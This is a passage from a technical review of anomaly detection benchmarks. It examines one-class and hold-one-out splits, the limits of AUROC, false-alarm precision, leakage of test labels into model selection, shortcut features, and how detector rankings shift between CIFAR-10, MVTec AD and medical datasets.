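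Ascárate and colleagues ran hold-one-out splits on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They represented each image by either its raw pixels or its code from a variational autoencoder trained on the normal images. They then scored anomalies with three simple methods: the distance to the nearest neighbours, the local outlier factor (which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours), and the isolation forest (which measures how quickly random cuts separate a point from the rest). Ten held-out classes and three methods give 30 rankings for each row of the table.

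| Dataset | Description | Leakage | AUROC below 50% | AUROC within 5 points of 50% | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

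On CIFAR-10 pixels, 13 of the 30 rankings were the wrong way round, compared with one of 30 on Fashion-MNIST pixels. Direction instability is the share of held-out classes that do not fit the more common direction, including those near chance. It is 0 when outliers always score clearly higher or always score clearly lower. At 0.50, neither direction fits more than half of the classes.

An obvious response is to use a better detector. Ascárate and colleagues reply that a better score on these particular classes could come from quirks of the dataset, and that someone who does not know what the next anomaly will be still cannot tell whether a high or a low score is the warning sign. That is true when the description of the images is fixed and the classes overlap heavily in it. But a detector can use a different description, and most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has consisted of learning descriptions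 in which the classes overlap less. Ascárate and colleagues accept that the interpretation of a benchmark depends on the features.

The claim that leakage predicts instability also rests on a small comparison, essentially one dataset with low leakage against two with high leakage. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage, yet the codes produced about seven times as many inverted rankings as the pixels, so something besides overlap between neighbours must affect how often rankings invert.

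Part of the finding applies to one-class splits. Leakage depends on the dataset and the description, whichever classes are normal, so pixel distances on CIFAR-10 are also unreliable when there is one normal class. In Bergman and colleagues' comparison, for instance, the one-class support vector machine on raw pixels scored 51.3% with automobiles as the normal class and 50.6% with trucks, barely better than guessing. The 43% figure does not apply, because the normal data in a one-class split are less varied and each AUROC covers nine kinds of outlier at once. When cars are the normal class, the average can hide that a method mistakes deer for cars if it detects frogs and ships.

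The results also don't show how often rankings invert for detectors with strong learned features, because Ascárate and colleagues did not test any. DN2's average of 71.7% on the hold-one-out split is well above chance, but it could still score below 50% on a class or two. The results do weaken one argument for replacing one-class splits with hold-one-out splits. Ahmed and Courville, who recommend hold-one-out splits, used detectors that had class labels. Without labels or good features, hold-one-out splits can be less stable than one-class splits.

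## Audits of the reported scores

Papers usually report a detector's performance on a one-class split as a single percentage, the mean AUROC over all normal classes. Readers cannot tell from this average which outliers the detector misses or how many of its alarms would be false in use, and researchers have sometimes used the test labels to obtain it.

### Ninety comparisons in one average

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of every class, so the AUROC for one normal class is the average of nine AUROCs, one for each outlier class. The mean over the ten normal classes is therefore an average over 90 pairs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021), in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, published all 90 pairwise AUROCs for a detector that averages 93.8%. The detector uses a network pretrained on ImageNet by contrastive learning and scores an image by how far its features are from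 clusters of normal features. Each column below is a normal class, each row is an outlier class, and bold marks the pairs under 80%. The four vehicles come first, then the six animals.

| Outliers | Plane | Car | Ship | Truck | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | – | 97.2 | 86.2 | 96.4 | 87.8 | 95.4 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| Car | 94.5 | – | 92.5 | **79.5** | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
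| Ship | 81.1 | 96.0 | – | 96.5 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Truck | 91.4 | **76.5** | 90.0 | – | 99.2 | 97.9 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| Bird | 95.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.9 | – | 91.1 | 90.2 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| Cat | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 90.5 | – | 93.8 | 81.9 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| Deer | 97.4 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.9 | **63.5** | 81.7 | – | 90.4 | 89.0 | **75.7** |
| Dog | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 90.5 | **58.4** | 93.5 | – | 95.8 | 91.9 |
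| Frog | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 92.3 | 96.1 | – | 98.3 |
| Horse | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | **79.7** | 83.1 | **69.2** | 85.3 | 97.6 | – |

Of the 90 pairs, 48 pair an animal class with a vehicle class. These average 98.7%, and only one of them (birds as the normal class, airplanes as outliers) is below 95%. The other 42 average 88.2% and include all seven hard pairs. With cats as the normal class and dogs as outliers, the detector scores 58.4%, not much better than guessing. A perfect score on that pair would raise the overall mean by less than half a point.

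The score also depends on which class in a pair is treated as normal. With dogs as the normal class and cats as outliers, the same detector scores 81.9%. One possible reason is that the cat photographs vary more, so the region that covers them also includes many dogs.

Averages also hide differences between detectors. CSI averages 94.3%, only half a point more than this detector, but each does better on five of the ten normal classes. CSI is almost five points worse on airplanes and almost five points better on birds. PixelCNN is a more extreme case in Xiao and colleagues' comparison, averaging 61.8% but ranging from 34.0% for ships to 99.5% for automobiles.

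Publishing the whole table takes only extra space, because the scores already exist. Ascárate and colleagues propose a shorter summary that reports the variance and interquartile range of the AUROCs beside their mean. Spread alone can mislead, however, because a detector that is bad at everything has very little spread. In their hold-one-out experiments on pixels, the AUROCs had a standard deviation of about 14 points on Fashion-MNIST, where few rankings were inverted, and only 8 on Imagenette, where many were close to chance. They therefore also want benchmarks to report neighbourhood leakage, their measure of how much the classes overlap. Benchmarks have the labels for every class needed to compute it, but a user with only one class can't.

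### False alarms when outliers are rare

In the one-class CIFAR-10 benchmark, nine in ten test images are outliers. A detector that catches 90% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of normal images at a given threshold raises 8,100 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 99.4% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% of inputs were outliers, which is closer to most real uses, 10,000 inputs would contain 100 outliers and 9,900 normal images. At the same threshold, the detector would catch 90 of the outliers and flag 495 of the normal images, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

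The share of alarms that are correct is the detector's precision. If π is the proportion of outliers among all inputs, r the share of outliers caught (the recall) and f the share of normal images flagged, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

AUROC is the area under a plot of r against f. Each rate is a proportion within one group, so π affects neither. Xiao and colleagues could therefore test with equal numbers of outliers and normal images and still compare their results with everyone else's. But for the same reason, a high AUROC does not guarantee high precision. Ahmed and Courville refused to report AUROC because of this, calling it optimistic when anomalies are rare and finding them is the main concern.

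They used average precision instead. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step and adds up

$$\sum_k \text{precision}_k\,(\text{recall}_k-\text{recall}_{k-1}).$$

In the six-image example from the first section, the ranking was truck, ship, horse, deer, horse, horse. Precision is 1 at the truck, 1 at the ship and 3/4 at the deer, so the average precision is 92%. If there were ten copies of each horse, the detector would raise ten false alarms before it reached the deer. Precision there would drop to 3/13, and average precision to 74%. The AUROC would remain 89%.

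Average precision needs adjusting before it is useful on a one-class test set, because random guessing scores 90% when nine images in ten are outliers. One can count each normal image several times to imitate a lower proportion of outliers. To imitate a proportion of 1% on CIFAR-10, each normal image has to count as 891. If horses are the normal class and one odd horse photograph outranks all the outliers, precision is only 83% when the detector has caught half of them. The benchmark has too few normal images for this adjustment. To catch 90% of outliers with 90% of alarms correct at that proportion, a detector can flag only 0.1% of normal images, or one of the 1,000 in the test set. The adjustment also requires guessing the proportion of outliers the detector will meet in use.

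The choice of measure can change which detector ranks first. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, compared 21 detectors on one-class splits of nine graph datasets, where each example is a network, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. SIGNET and CVTGAD had the highest AUROCs. But when Lu and Yan chose among saved versions of the detectors without using test labels, OCGTL had the largest area under the precision-recall curve and the lowest false-alarm rate at 95% recall.

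### Thresholds without outliers

AUROC needs no threshold, but a detector in use has to decide which inputs to flag. Hayashi and colleagues describe choosing the threshold as a separate step after scoring. With only normal data available, one can hold back some normal images and put the threshold where it flags, say, 5% of them. This fixes the false-alarm rate but leaves the recall unknown, and the AUROC does not settle it. Three detectors with an AUROC of 93.8% could behave very differently at that threshold:

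| How the scores fall | Outliers caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 6.2% of normal images score above every outlier, and the rest score below every outlier | 0% |
| Normal images and outliers follow bell curves of equal width | about 70% |
| 87.6% of outliers score above every normal image, and the rest score like normal images | about 88% |

The first detector has an excellent ranking except for a few strange normal images, which push the threshold above all the outliers. Reporting recall at a fixed false-alarm rate would reveal this problem, and Ye and colleagues reported their results that way. Setting the threshold requires holding back normal data that could have been used for training. A fifth of a 1,300-image ImageNet class is only 260 images, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate depends on the 13 strangest. The measured recall also applies only to the benchmark's outliers,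 and the threshold is valid only while normal inputs stay the same.

### How test labels get into the settings

A detector trained only on normal images can still benefit from labelled outliers if researchers choose its settings by test score. Suppose a training run saves 20 versions of a network, each with a true AUROC of 70%. If each measurement has an independent random error of about 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 73.7% on average, almost four points too high by luck alone. When the versions differ in quality, choosing by test score also gives the detector a real advantage that a user without labelled outliers could not get.

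Lu and Yan tried to separate real improvement from the gain that comes from choosing a model version on the test data. They trained the 12 detectors of UB-GOLD, a graph benchmark whose published code keeps the version with the highest test AUROC. Choosing that version instead of the last one raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24). They then repeatedly split the test graphs of eight datasets in half, chose a version on one half and measured it on the other. Of a total gain of 6.5 points, 2.9 carried over to the other half, and the remaining 3.6 came from choosing and reporting on the same graphs. When they shuffled the labels at random, choosing the best version still raised the measured score by 3.8 points.

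Using test labels to choose a version or other settings is common in this field. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined, eight did so, five did not, and one was unclear. The ranking changed less than the scores, since the same two detectors had the highest AUROC under every rule for choosing a version with tuned settings. These results are for graph data, so they don't show how much the same practice raised the CIFAR-10 scores. Yamaç and colleagues, for instance, chose versions of their image detectors using labelled outliers from a validation set. Separate validation data remove most of the luck from the choice, but the detectors still benefit from being chosen with labels.

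Settings other than the stopping time can matter more. On the CIFAR-100 superclasses, Xiao and colleagues' detector scored 80.7% when they enlarged the small images by repeating pixels, and 92.6% with a smoother method. Doubling the network's width lowered the score from 92.6% to 87.2%, although the wider network was better at classifying ImageNet. They compared these options, along with the pretraining method and the distance measure, on the one-class task, and cited good performance there as a reason for some of their choices. *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2025) similarly found, across nearly 500 datasets and 13 algorithms, that changing an algorithm's settings often affected performance more than changing the algorithm.

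### Data augmentation as a hidden setting

Self-supervised detectors learn from altered copies of the normal images, and the choice of alteration is a setting. In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) tested 13 alterations on 420 tasks. In 360 of these, one class of a dataset was normal and one other class supplied the outliers. In the other 60, they made the anomalies by erasing a patch of a normal image, turning the image upside down or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly how the outliers differed from the normal data.

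They used three detectors: a classifier that predicts the alteration, like Golan and El-Yaniv's; an autoencoder that learns to undo it; and DeepSAD, which pulls normal images towards a centre, as Deep SVDD does, and pushes altered copies away. The first three columns below give the classifier's results on the artificial anomalies, and the last three give results for all the detectors on ordinary CIFAR-10 classes.

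| Alteration in training | Erased patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | Other class: classifier | Other class: autoencoder | Other class: DeepSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a patch | 79.7% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 60.4% | 59.2% |
| Turning upside down | 63.9% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Inverting colours | 64.5% | 71.7% | 99.4% | 75.3% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Rotations, flips and shifts | 76.0% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 62.1% | 68.2% |

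Each artificial anomaly was easiest to detect after training on the same alteration. More importantly, training on a different alteration could make detection worse. When the anomalies had erased patches, nine of the 13 alterations made the autoencoder significantly worse than an ordinary autoencoder trained without alterations. Only the three that changed a small part of the image helped. Patch size also mattered. The anomalies had patches averaging 19% of the image's width, and training with patches of up to 40% helped, while patches of 60% or more made detection worse.

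On real classes, rotating and flipping worked best for both the autoencoder and DeepSAD across the four datasets, but no alteration was best for all three detectors on CIFAR-10. Yoo and colleagues conclude that picking a suitable alteration for each dataset, as some papers do, creates an illusion of success. They raise the same concern about outlier exposure, where researchers used one collection of outside images for CIFAR-10 and another for ImageNet. That example is weaker, since replacing the first collection with CIFAR-100 later made almost no difference. Rotation can also be chosen without test labels, since Tack and colleagues' rule selects it from normal images alone. But Tack and colleagues proposed that rule after researchers had already seen rotation succeed on CIFAR-10.

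Yoo and colleagues suggest choosing the alteration with the help of unlabelled test images. If it resembles the real anomalies, the normal training images and their altered copies should together cover much the same region of feature space as the test set. One can therefore look for the alteration that makes

$$\text{dist}(D_{\text{train}}\cup D_{\text{altered}},\,D_{\text{test}})$$

small, where dist measures the distance between two sets of feature vectors. Yoo et al., in *DSV*, developed this into a score for comparing trained models, which did better than a wide range of alternatives on 21 tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) adjusts the alteration during training instead. Both need an unlabelled collection that contains anomalies. A factory may well have one, but Hayashi and colleagues would no longer call this learning from one class.

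Lu and Yan tested a rule that needs only normal data and keeps the version with the lowest average anomaly score on normal examples held back from training. The rule recovered only about one of the five points lost by giving up test labels, and it used a fifth of the normal training data. Lu and Yan recommend that researchers report how they chose every setting and label any score chosen with test labels as an upper bound.

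### Right answers for irrelevant reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended gestures. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that get correct answers from irrelevant features. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for this effect in a kernel density estimate, an autoencoder and a deep one-class detector. They used photographs of defective products and artificially corrupted digits, because both come with a record of which pixels are anomalous.

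Their method traces an anomaly score back through the detector to find how much each pixel contributed. They then compare this map with the true location of the anomaly by cosine similarity, which they call explanation accuracy. The Clever Hans score is the AUROC minus the explanation accuracy. In each of these examples, the AUROC is high and the explanation accuracy is low:

| Detector | Product | AUROC | Explanation accuracy | What drove the score in the example shown |
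|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | Wood | 94.7% | 32.1% | The grain, more than the small holes |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0% | 25.9% | Fine details near the edge, not the dirt in the centre |
| Deep one-class detector | Zipper | 92.4% | 17.5% | The border of the fabric, more than the open teeth |

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the structure of the detectors rather than to accidental patterns in the data. In a space with many dimensions, an image is at nearly the same distance from every training image. The density estimate then behaves almost like an average of those distances, and

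$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\|x-x_j\|^2=\|x-\bar x\|^2+\text{constant},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image. So the score mostly measures how far an image is from the average, and ordinary wood grain contributes to that as much as a defect does.

A detector can, however, have a high Clever Hans score without using an irrelevant cue. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels and a detector relies equally on 20 of them and on nothing else. Its explanation accuracy is only about 45%, even though every pixel it uses is relevant. The example images are more convincing than the scores because they show detectors relying on the wrong part of the product.

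Averaging the three detectors' standardized scores reduced the effect, since each detector had different weaknesses. The average also had a lower AUROC than the deep detector alone, so a researcher who selects by AUROC would reject it. Kauffmann and colleagues expect the combination to generalize better, but they did not test this on changed data.

A later study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), examined a detector that compares the pixels of a product photograph with those of its nearest training images, and found that it relied partly on fine pixel noise in the background. The researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths this noise away. The detector then missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score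 of PatchCore, a much stronger detector with pretrained features, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

Part of this loss came from keeping the old threshold. Removing the noise lowered all the anomaly scores, so more defects fell below it. Blurring every image before detection brought the F1 scores on the changed photographs back to 0.93 and 0.96. But this fix requires first discovering that fine detail is the irrelevant cue, and blurring could hide a hairline crack. A one-class split would not reveal that a detector depends on such a cue, because the training and test images have gone through the same processing.

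One-class splits can contain shortcuts of their own. In one of Lu and Yan's datasets, a rule that uses only graph size reaches 98.7%. On six datasets, they paired normal and anomalous graphs of similar size and retested eight detectors without retraining them. The average AUROC fell from 61.1% to 53.8%. Matching removes the shortcut but discards test examples, and it works only for a property that someone has thought to check.

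In photographs, detectors may be separating classes by their backgrounds. Yoo and colleagues compared Deep SVDD with DeepSAD on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the normal class and rotation as the alteration. Rotation improved the average and the detection of birds, deer and frogs, but it made cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily, harder to detect. They attribute this to Deep SVDD's use of the background, since cars and trucks stand on the ground while airplanes are mostly seen against the sky. They did not test this explanation by altering the backgrounds.

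*Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct test with two normal classes, waterbirds and landbirds. The outliers were pictures of water or land with no bird. Five established detectors caught only 23% to 42% of these, presumably because the familiar background made the pictures look normal. A detector that first isolates the bird with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to an object or to the background, caught 99%. A one-class equivalent would be to train on airplanes and test on empty skies. A segmentation network learns from many images with labelled outlines, so using one there would give the detector information about which pixels belong to the airplane, which it is otherwise supposed to learn from 5,000 photographs.

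## Comparisons with anomalies that were not made from class labels

In a one-class split, the outliers are a different kind of object from the normal data, such as trucks when the normal class is horses. Many anomalies that matter in practice are small changes to the same kind of object, such as a scratch on a metal part or a lesion in a scan of an otherwise healthy brain. Ahmed and Courville objected to one-class splits partly because of this difference. A detector that is good at one task could still be good at the other, and researchers have now tested enough detectors on both to check whether this is true.

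### Defects in manufactured products

MVTec AD is the usual test on real defects. It contains five textures, such as carpet and wood, and ten kinds of object, such as bottles and screws (Deng and Li, 2022, *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*). The training set has 3,629 photographs without defects, about 240 per category, and the test set has 1,725 with and without defects. A detector trains on one category at a time, as in a one-class split, but the outliers are damaged examples of that category.

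Deng and Li's own detector, reverse distillation, works in four steps:

1. A network pretrained on ImageNet, the teacher, turns an image into three maps of features, from fine detail in the early layers to larger structures in the later ones. Its weights never change.
2. A small trainable network compresses the three maps into one short code.
3. A second network, the student, tries to rebuild the teacher's maps from the code. It trains only on normal images.
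4. At test time, the detector compares the two sets of maps position by position.

If $f_E^k(h,w)$ is the teacher's feature vector at position (h, w) of map k and $f_D^k(h,w)$ is the student's, the anomaly map is

$$M^k(h,w)=1-\cos\big(f_E^k(h,w),\,f_D^k(h,w)\big).$$

A crack changes the teacher's features at that spot, but the student has only learned to reconstruct intact surfaces, so its features should differ from the teacher's there.

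On the one-class split of CIFAR-10, reverse distillation scored 86.5% and Golan and El-Yaniv's geometric transformations scored 86.0%. On MVTec AD, reverse distillation scored 98.5%, but Deng and Li list geometric transformations at only 67.2%, 31 points lower.

*GeneralAD* (Sträter, Salehi and colleagues, 2024) compared more detectors on both, and the table combines its figures with those above. *PANDA*, *Transformaly* and the mean-shifted loss adapt or compare pretrained features. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2022) trains a classifier to separate normal images from imitations that an image generator produced early in its training. PatchCore and SimpleNet examine an image patch by patch.

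| Detector | Main target | One-class CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake It Till You Make It* | Other classes | 99.1% | 86.4% |
| Transformaly | Other classes | 98.3% | 87.9% |
| Mean-shifted loss | Other classes | 97.2% | 85.5% |
| PANDA | Other classes | 96.2% | 86.5% |
| Geometric transformations | Other classes | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Reverse distillation | Defects | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| SimpleNet | Defects | 86.5% | 99.6% |
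| PatchCore | Defects | 67.2% | 99.2% |
| GeneralAD | Both | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Each of the first four detectors scores more than nine points higher than each of the three defect detectors on CIFAR-10, but more than ten points lower on MVTec AD. Someone who chose a detector for a factory by its CIFAR-10 score would therefore have picked one of those four, which are worse at finding defects, unless they had picked GeneralAD.

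The table probably exaggerates the conflict, because most of these detectors were included because they led one benchmark or the other. Detectors that are mediocre on both would rarely appear in such a comparison, and including many of them would weaken the negative relationship.

Methods also rank differently on different defect datasets. VisA, a newer collection of twelve kinds of object, includes more complicated products and photographs with several items. SimpleNet has the highest MVTec AD score in the table, but Sträter and colleagues list it at 87.9% on VisA, below PatchCore (94.2%) and reverse distillation (96.0%). So part of the disagreement between CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD results may be ordinary variation between datasets. PatchCore's gap is much larger than that, though, with scores above 94% on both defect datasets and 67.2% on CIFAR-10.

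### Local and whole-image evidence

The reversal occurs because small and large anomalies call for different ways of combining evidence from different parts of an image. A defect may cover less than 1% of a photograph, while an object from another class covers most of it.

Suppose a detector divides an image into 1,369 patches and gives each patch an anomaly score. On normal images, the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scratch raises the scores of 10 patches by 5 each, and a foreign object raises all 1,369 scores by 0.2. The detector can average all the patches or only the 10 highest:

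| Image score | AUROC for the scratch | AUROC for the foreign object |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 83% | almost 100% |
| Average of the 10 highest | almost 100% | about 82% |

Averaging all the patch scores dilutes the scratch, since 10 × 5 spread over 1,369 patches adds less than 0.04 to the average. Keeping only the highest scores discards most of the evidence about the foreign object, because it makes every patch look slightly odd. Scores for neighbouring patches are not independent in real images, so the exact figures mean little, but the trade-off is the same.

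Deng and Li changed their scoring rule for this reason. On MVTec AD they scored each image by the highest value in the combined anomaly map, arguing that an average is unfair to images with small defects. On CIFAR-10 they used the sum of all the values. The 98.5% and 86.5% results therefore come from two versions of the detector, each adjusted to the expected size of the anomaly.

The depth of the features also affects detection. Reverse distillation scored 90.1% on MVTec AD with only the first of the three feature maps, 97.5% with only the second, 97.2% with only the third and 98.5% with all three. In the transistor category, where some parts are intact but in the wrong place, it scored 97.3% with the third map alone and 94.5% with the second and third together. A misplaced part looks normal close up, so detecting it requires features that cover more of the surroundings.

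The same limitation may explain PatchCore's low score on CIFAR-10. A patch of grass or sky looks the same behind a horse as behind a deer, and a detector that scores each patch separately cannot detect that the patches together form the wrong animal. Sträter and colleagues give this explanation for SimpleNet.

Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection via Multi-Scale Contrasted Memory*, had already criticized detectors for focusing on either small local anomalies or whole objects. They instead stored typical normal features at several depths of a network and added up an image's deviations from them. They gave the later layers more weight, which they say makes the detector more sensitive to whole objects, so even the combined score includes a guess about the anomalies.

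### One detector for both

GeneralAD handles both tasks by using a scoring network that can compare each patch with all the others. To train this network, GeneralAD adds random noise to some of the patch features from a pretrained vision transformer, and the network learns to identify the noisy ones.

Using GeneralAD still requires knowing roughly how large the anomalies are. For defects, Sträter and colleagues added noise to random patches and averaged the 10 highest patch scores, while for CIFAR-10 they added noise to every patch and averaged all 1,369 scores. When they used the noise meant for defects on CIFAR-10, the score fell from 99.3% to 96.6%. These adjustments are small compared with changing detectors, but they rely on information about outliers that the normal images alone could not provide.

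The pretrained network matters too. GeneralAD uses DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of images without labels. To see how much of the result was due to the network, Sträter and colleagues tried different networks with several detectors:

| Detector | Network | One-class CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformaly | ViT | 98.3% | 87.9% |
| Transformaly | DINOv2 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
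| SimpleNet | WideResNet50 | 86.5% | 99.6% |
| SimpleNet | DINOv2 | 83.7% | 97.7% |
| GeneralAD | ViT | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| GeneralAD | CLIP | 93.9% | 98.5% |
| GeneralAD | DINOv2 | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The reversal remained when Transformaly and SimpleNet used the same network, so it comes partly from how detectors use the features. But with an ordinary ViT, GeneralAD was no better than Transformaly at finding defects, so its success on both tasks depended on a suitable network as well as the new method.

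Some anomalies remain hard for all of these detectors. MVTec LOCO adds logical anomalies, in which every part is intact but the arrangement is wrong. GeneralAD scored 84.9% there, SimpleNet 77.6% and Transformaly 65.4%. GeneralAD also had to train on shuffled patches to reach 84.9%, and the same shuffling reduced its CIFAR-10 score to 93.6%.

The ranking of detectors can also differ between one-class splits, depending on whether the images are colour photographs or small grey pictures of clothes. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* notes that detectors specialising in defects do better on Fashion-MNIST than on other class-based benchmarks. Reverse distillation, for example, scored 95.0% on Fashion-MNIST, while *Fake It Till You Make It* scored 79.9% there and 99.1% on CIFAR-10.

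### Defects with foundation-model features

Networks such as DINOv2 are often called foundation models, because one network trained on a huge collection of images serves many later tasks. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) covered larger and larger areas of a photograph with artificial damage and measured how far such networks' features moved. For both networks in the experiment, the distance grew with the damaged area.

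This helps explain why other classes are easy to detect with pretrained features. Replacing a horse with a truck changes most of the image and should change the features a lot, while a hairline crack barely changes them. A high score on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a network's features are sensitive enough for inspection work.

Zhai and colleagues' detector, FoundAD, trains a small network to move the features of artificially damaged images back to those of the undamaged originals. At test time, it measures how far the network moves each patch's features and averages the largest movements. With features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and a single normal photograph per category, it scored 96.1% on MVTec AD and 92.6% on VisA. With four photographs per category, it scored 97.1% and 94.4%.

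These scores come from one model that covers all the categories of a dataset, which is much harder for some older detectors than having a separate model for each category. With one photograph per category, PatchCore scored 83.4% on MVTec AD with separate models and 63.7% with a single model for all 15 categories. As with the merged classes of CIFAR-10, more variety in the normal data made the task harder.

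### Medical scans and detectors given four images

*InCTRLv2* (Zhu, Niu and Pang, 2026) provides a more even comparison because it tests the same detectors on class-based, industrial and medical data. Each detector received at most four normal images from the dataset it was tested on, and the table shows the results with four. The industrial column averages results over five datasets, including MVTec AD and VisA, and the medical column averages results over three datasets of head and brain scans.

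| Detector | One-class CIFAR-10 | Industrial | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCTRLv2 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 93.9% |
| InCTRL | 94.0% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| WinCLIP | 92.7% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| SPADE | 83.6% | 72.5% | 69.6% |
| ResAD | 78.1% | 89.3% | 82.2% |
| PatchCore | 63.9% | 82.8% | 82.3% |

InCTRLv2 is first in every column of the table, but it trains on labelled defects from another dataset, as do InCTRL and ResAD. WinCLIP compares images with written descriptions of flawless and damaged objects. Only SPADE and PatchCore rely on normal images and pretrained features alone, and CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to their order on the industrial and medical datasets. SPADE, which scores whole images by their nearest neighbours as DN2 does, beats PatchCore by almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on all eight of those datasets.

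So the reversal does not depend on picking the leaders of each benchmark. It also appears on medical images, where one might expect whole-image detectors to do better because tumours can be large.

The medical average also hides a difference between two collections of brain scans. WinCLIP scored 94.1% and PatchCore 79.4% on BrainMRI, but on BraTS WinCLIP scored 68.5% and PatchCore 86.9%. Choosing between them using only one collection could lead to the worse detector for the other.

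Reverse distillation varies just as much. Zhu (2026), in *Deep Semantic Iterative Reconstruction*, lists its scores on nine medical datasets, with a separate model for each:

| Images | Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | BR35H | 99.6% |
| Brain scans | Brain Tumor | 93.2% |
| Brain scans | BraTS | 74.8% |
| Chest X-rays | RSNA | 74.7% |
| Chest X-rays | VinCXR | 57.8% |
| Retinal layers | OCT2017 | 97.3% |
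| Photographs of the retina | APTOS | 90.2% |
| Photographs of the retina | LAG | 67.5% |
| Skin | ISIC | 68.3% |

The three brain datasets all concern tumours, but their scores differ by as much as 25 points. On VinCXR, the detector that reached 98.5% on industrial defects scores not far above chance. This range would not have been predictable from the CIFAR-10 or MVTec AD scores. A crack stands out in a bottle that otherwise looks nearly identical to the others, but a lung abnormality can be faint and blend into ribs and blood vessels, which vary among healthy people. Differences in how hospitals collected the healthy and diseased images could also make some of these datasets easier than the underlying medical task.

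### Which properties of a benchmark matter

Comparing whole datasets cannot show which of their differences affects the results. CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD, for example, differ in anomaly size, resolution, amount of training data and much else. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), which extends their 2013 workshop paper, Emmott, Das and colleagues instead built thousands of benchmarks from labelled data and deliberately varied a few properties.

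They started with 19 public datasets of numerical measurements and divided each into a normal group and an anomalous group. When a dataset had more than two classes, they put classes that are easily confused on opposite sides, so that the anomalies would not be too obvious. They then drew samples that differed in four respects:

- **Point difficulty.** A classifier trained with all the labels estimates how likely each example is to belong to the other group. The average of these probabilities is the difficulty of the benchmark.
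- **Rarity.** Anomalies make up between 0.1% and 10% of the data, or an uncontrolled share.
- **Clustering.** This is $\log(\sigma_n^2/\sigma_a^2)$, where $\sigma_n^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the variances of the normal examples and the anomalies. It is positive when the anomalies are more tightly packed. For the narrow cluster in the earlier bell-curve example, it would be log 100, or about 4.6.
- **Irrelevant features.** The researchers added columns of shuffled values, which carry no information, until the average distance between examples had grown by up to a factor of two. Doubling it takes about three useless columns for every original one.

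They ran eight detectors on the resulting 25,685 benchmarks. The detectors trained on unlabelled data with the anomalies mixed in, unlike in a one-class split.

In 41% of the benchmarks, no detector's AUROC was distinguishable from chance under a strict test. This share rose from 28% at the lowest level of point difficulty to 75% at the highest. Emmott and colleagues discarded these benchmarks and fitted a statistical model to the remaining scores, using the four properties, the source dataset and the choice of detector. The full model explained 50% of the variance in (transformed) AUROC and 64% of the variance in average precision, measured relative to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the explained variance falls when one factor is removed from the model.

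| Factor left out | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 24.0 | 11.9 |
| Rarity | 7.1 | 22.7 |
| Choice of detector | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Point difficulty | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant features | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Clustering | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| All four varied properties | 18.0 | 40.2 |

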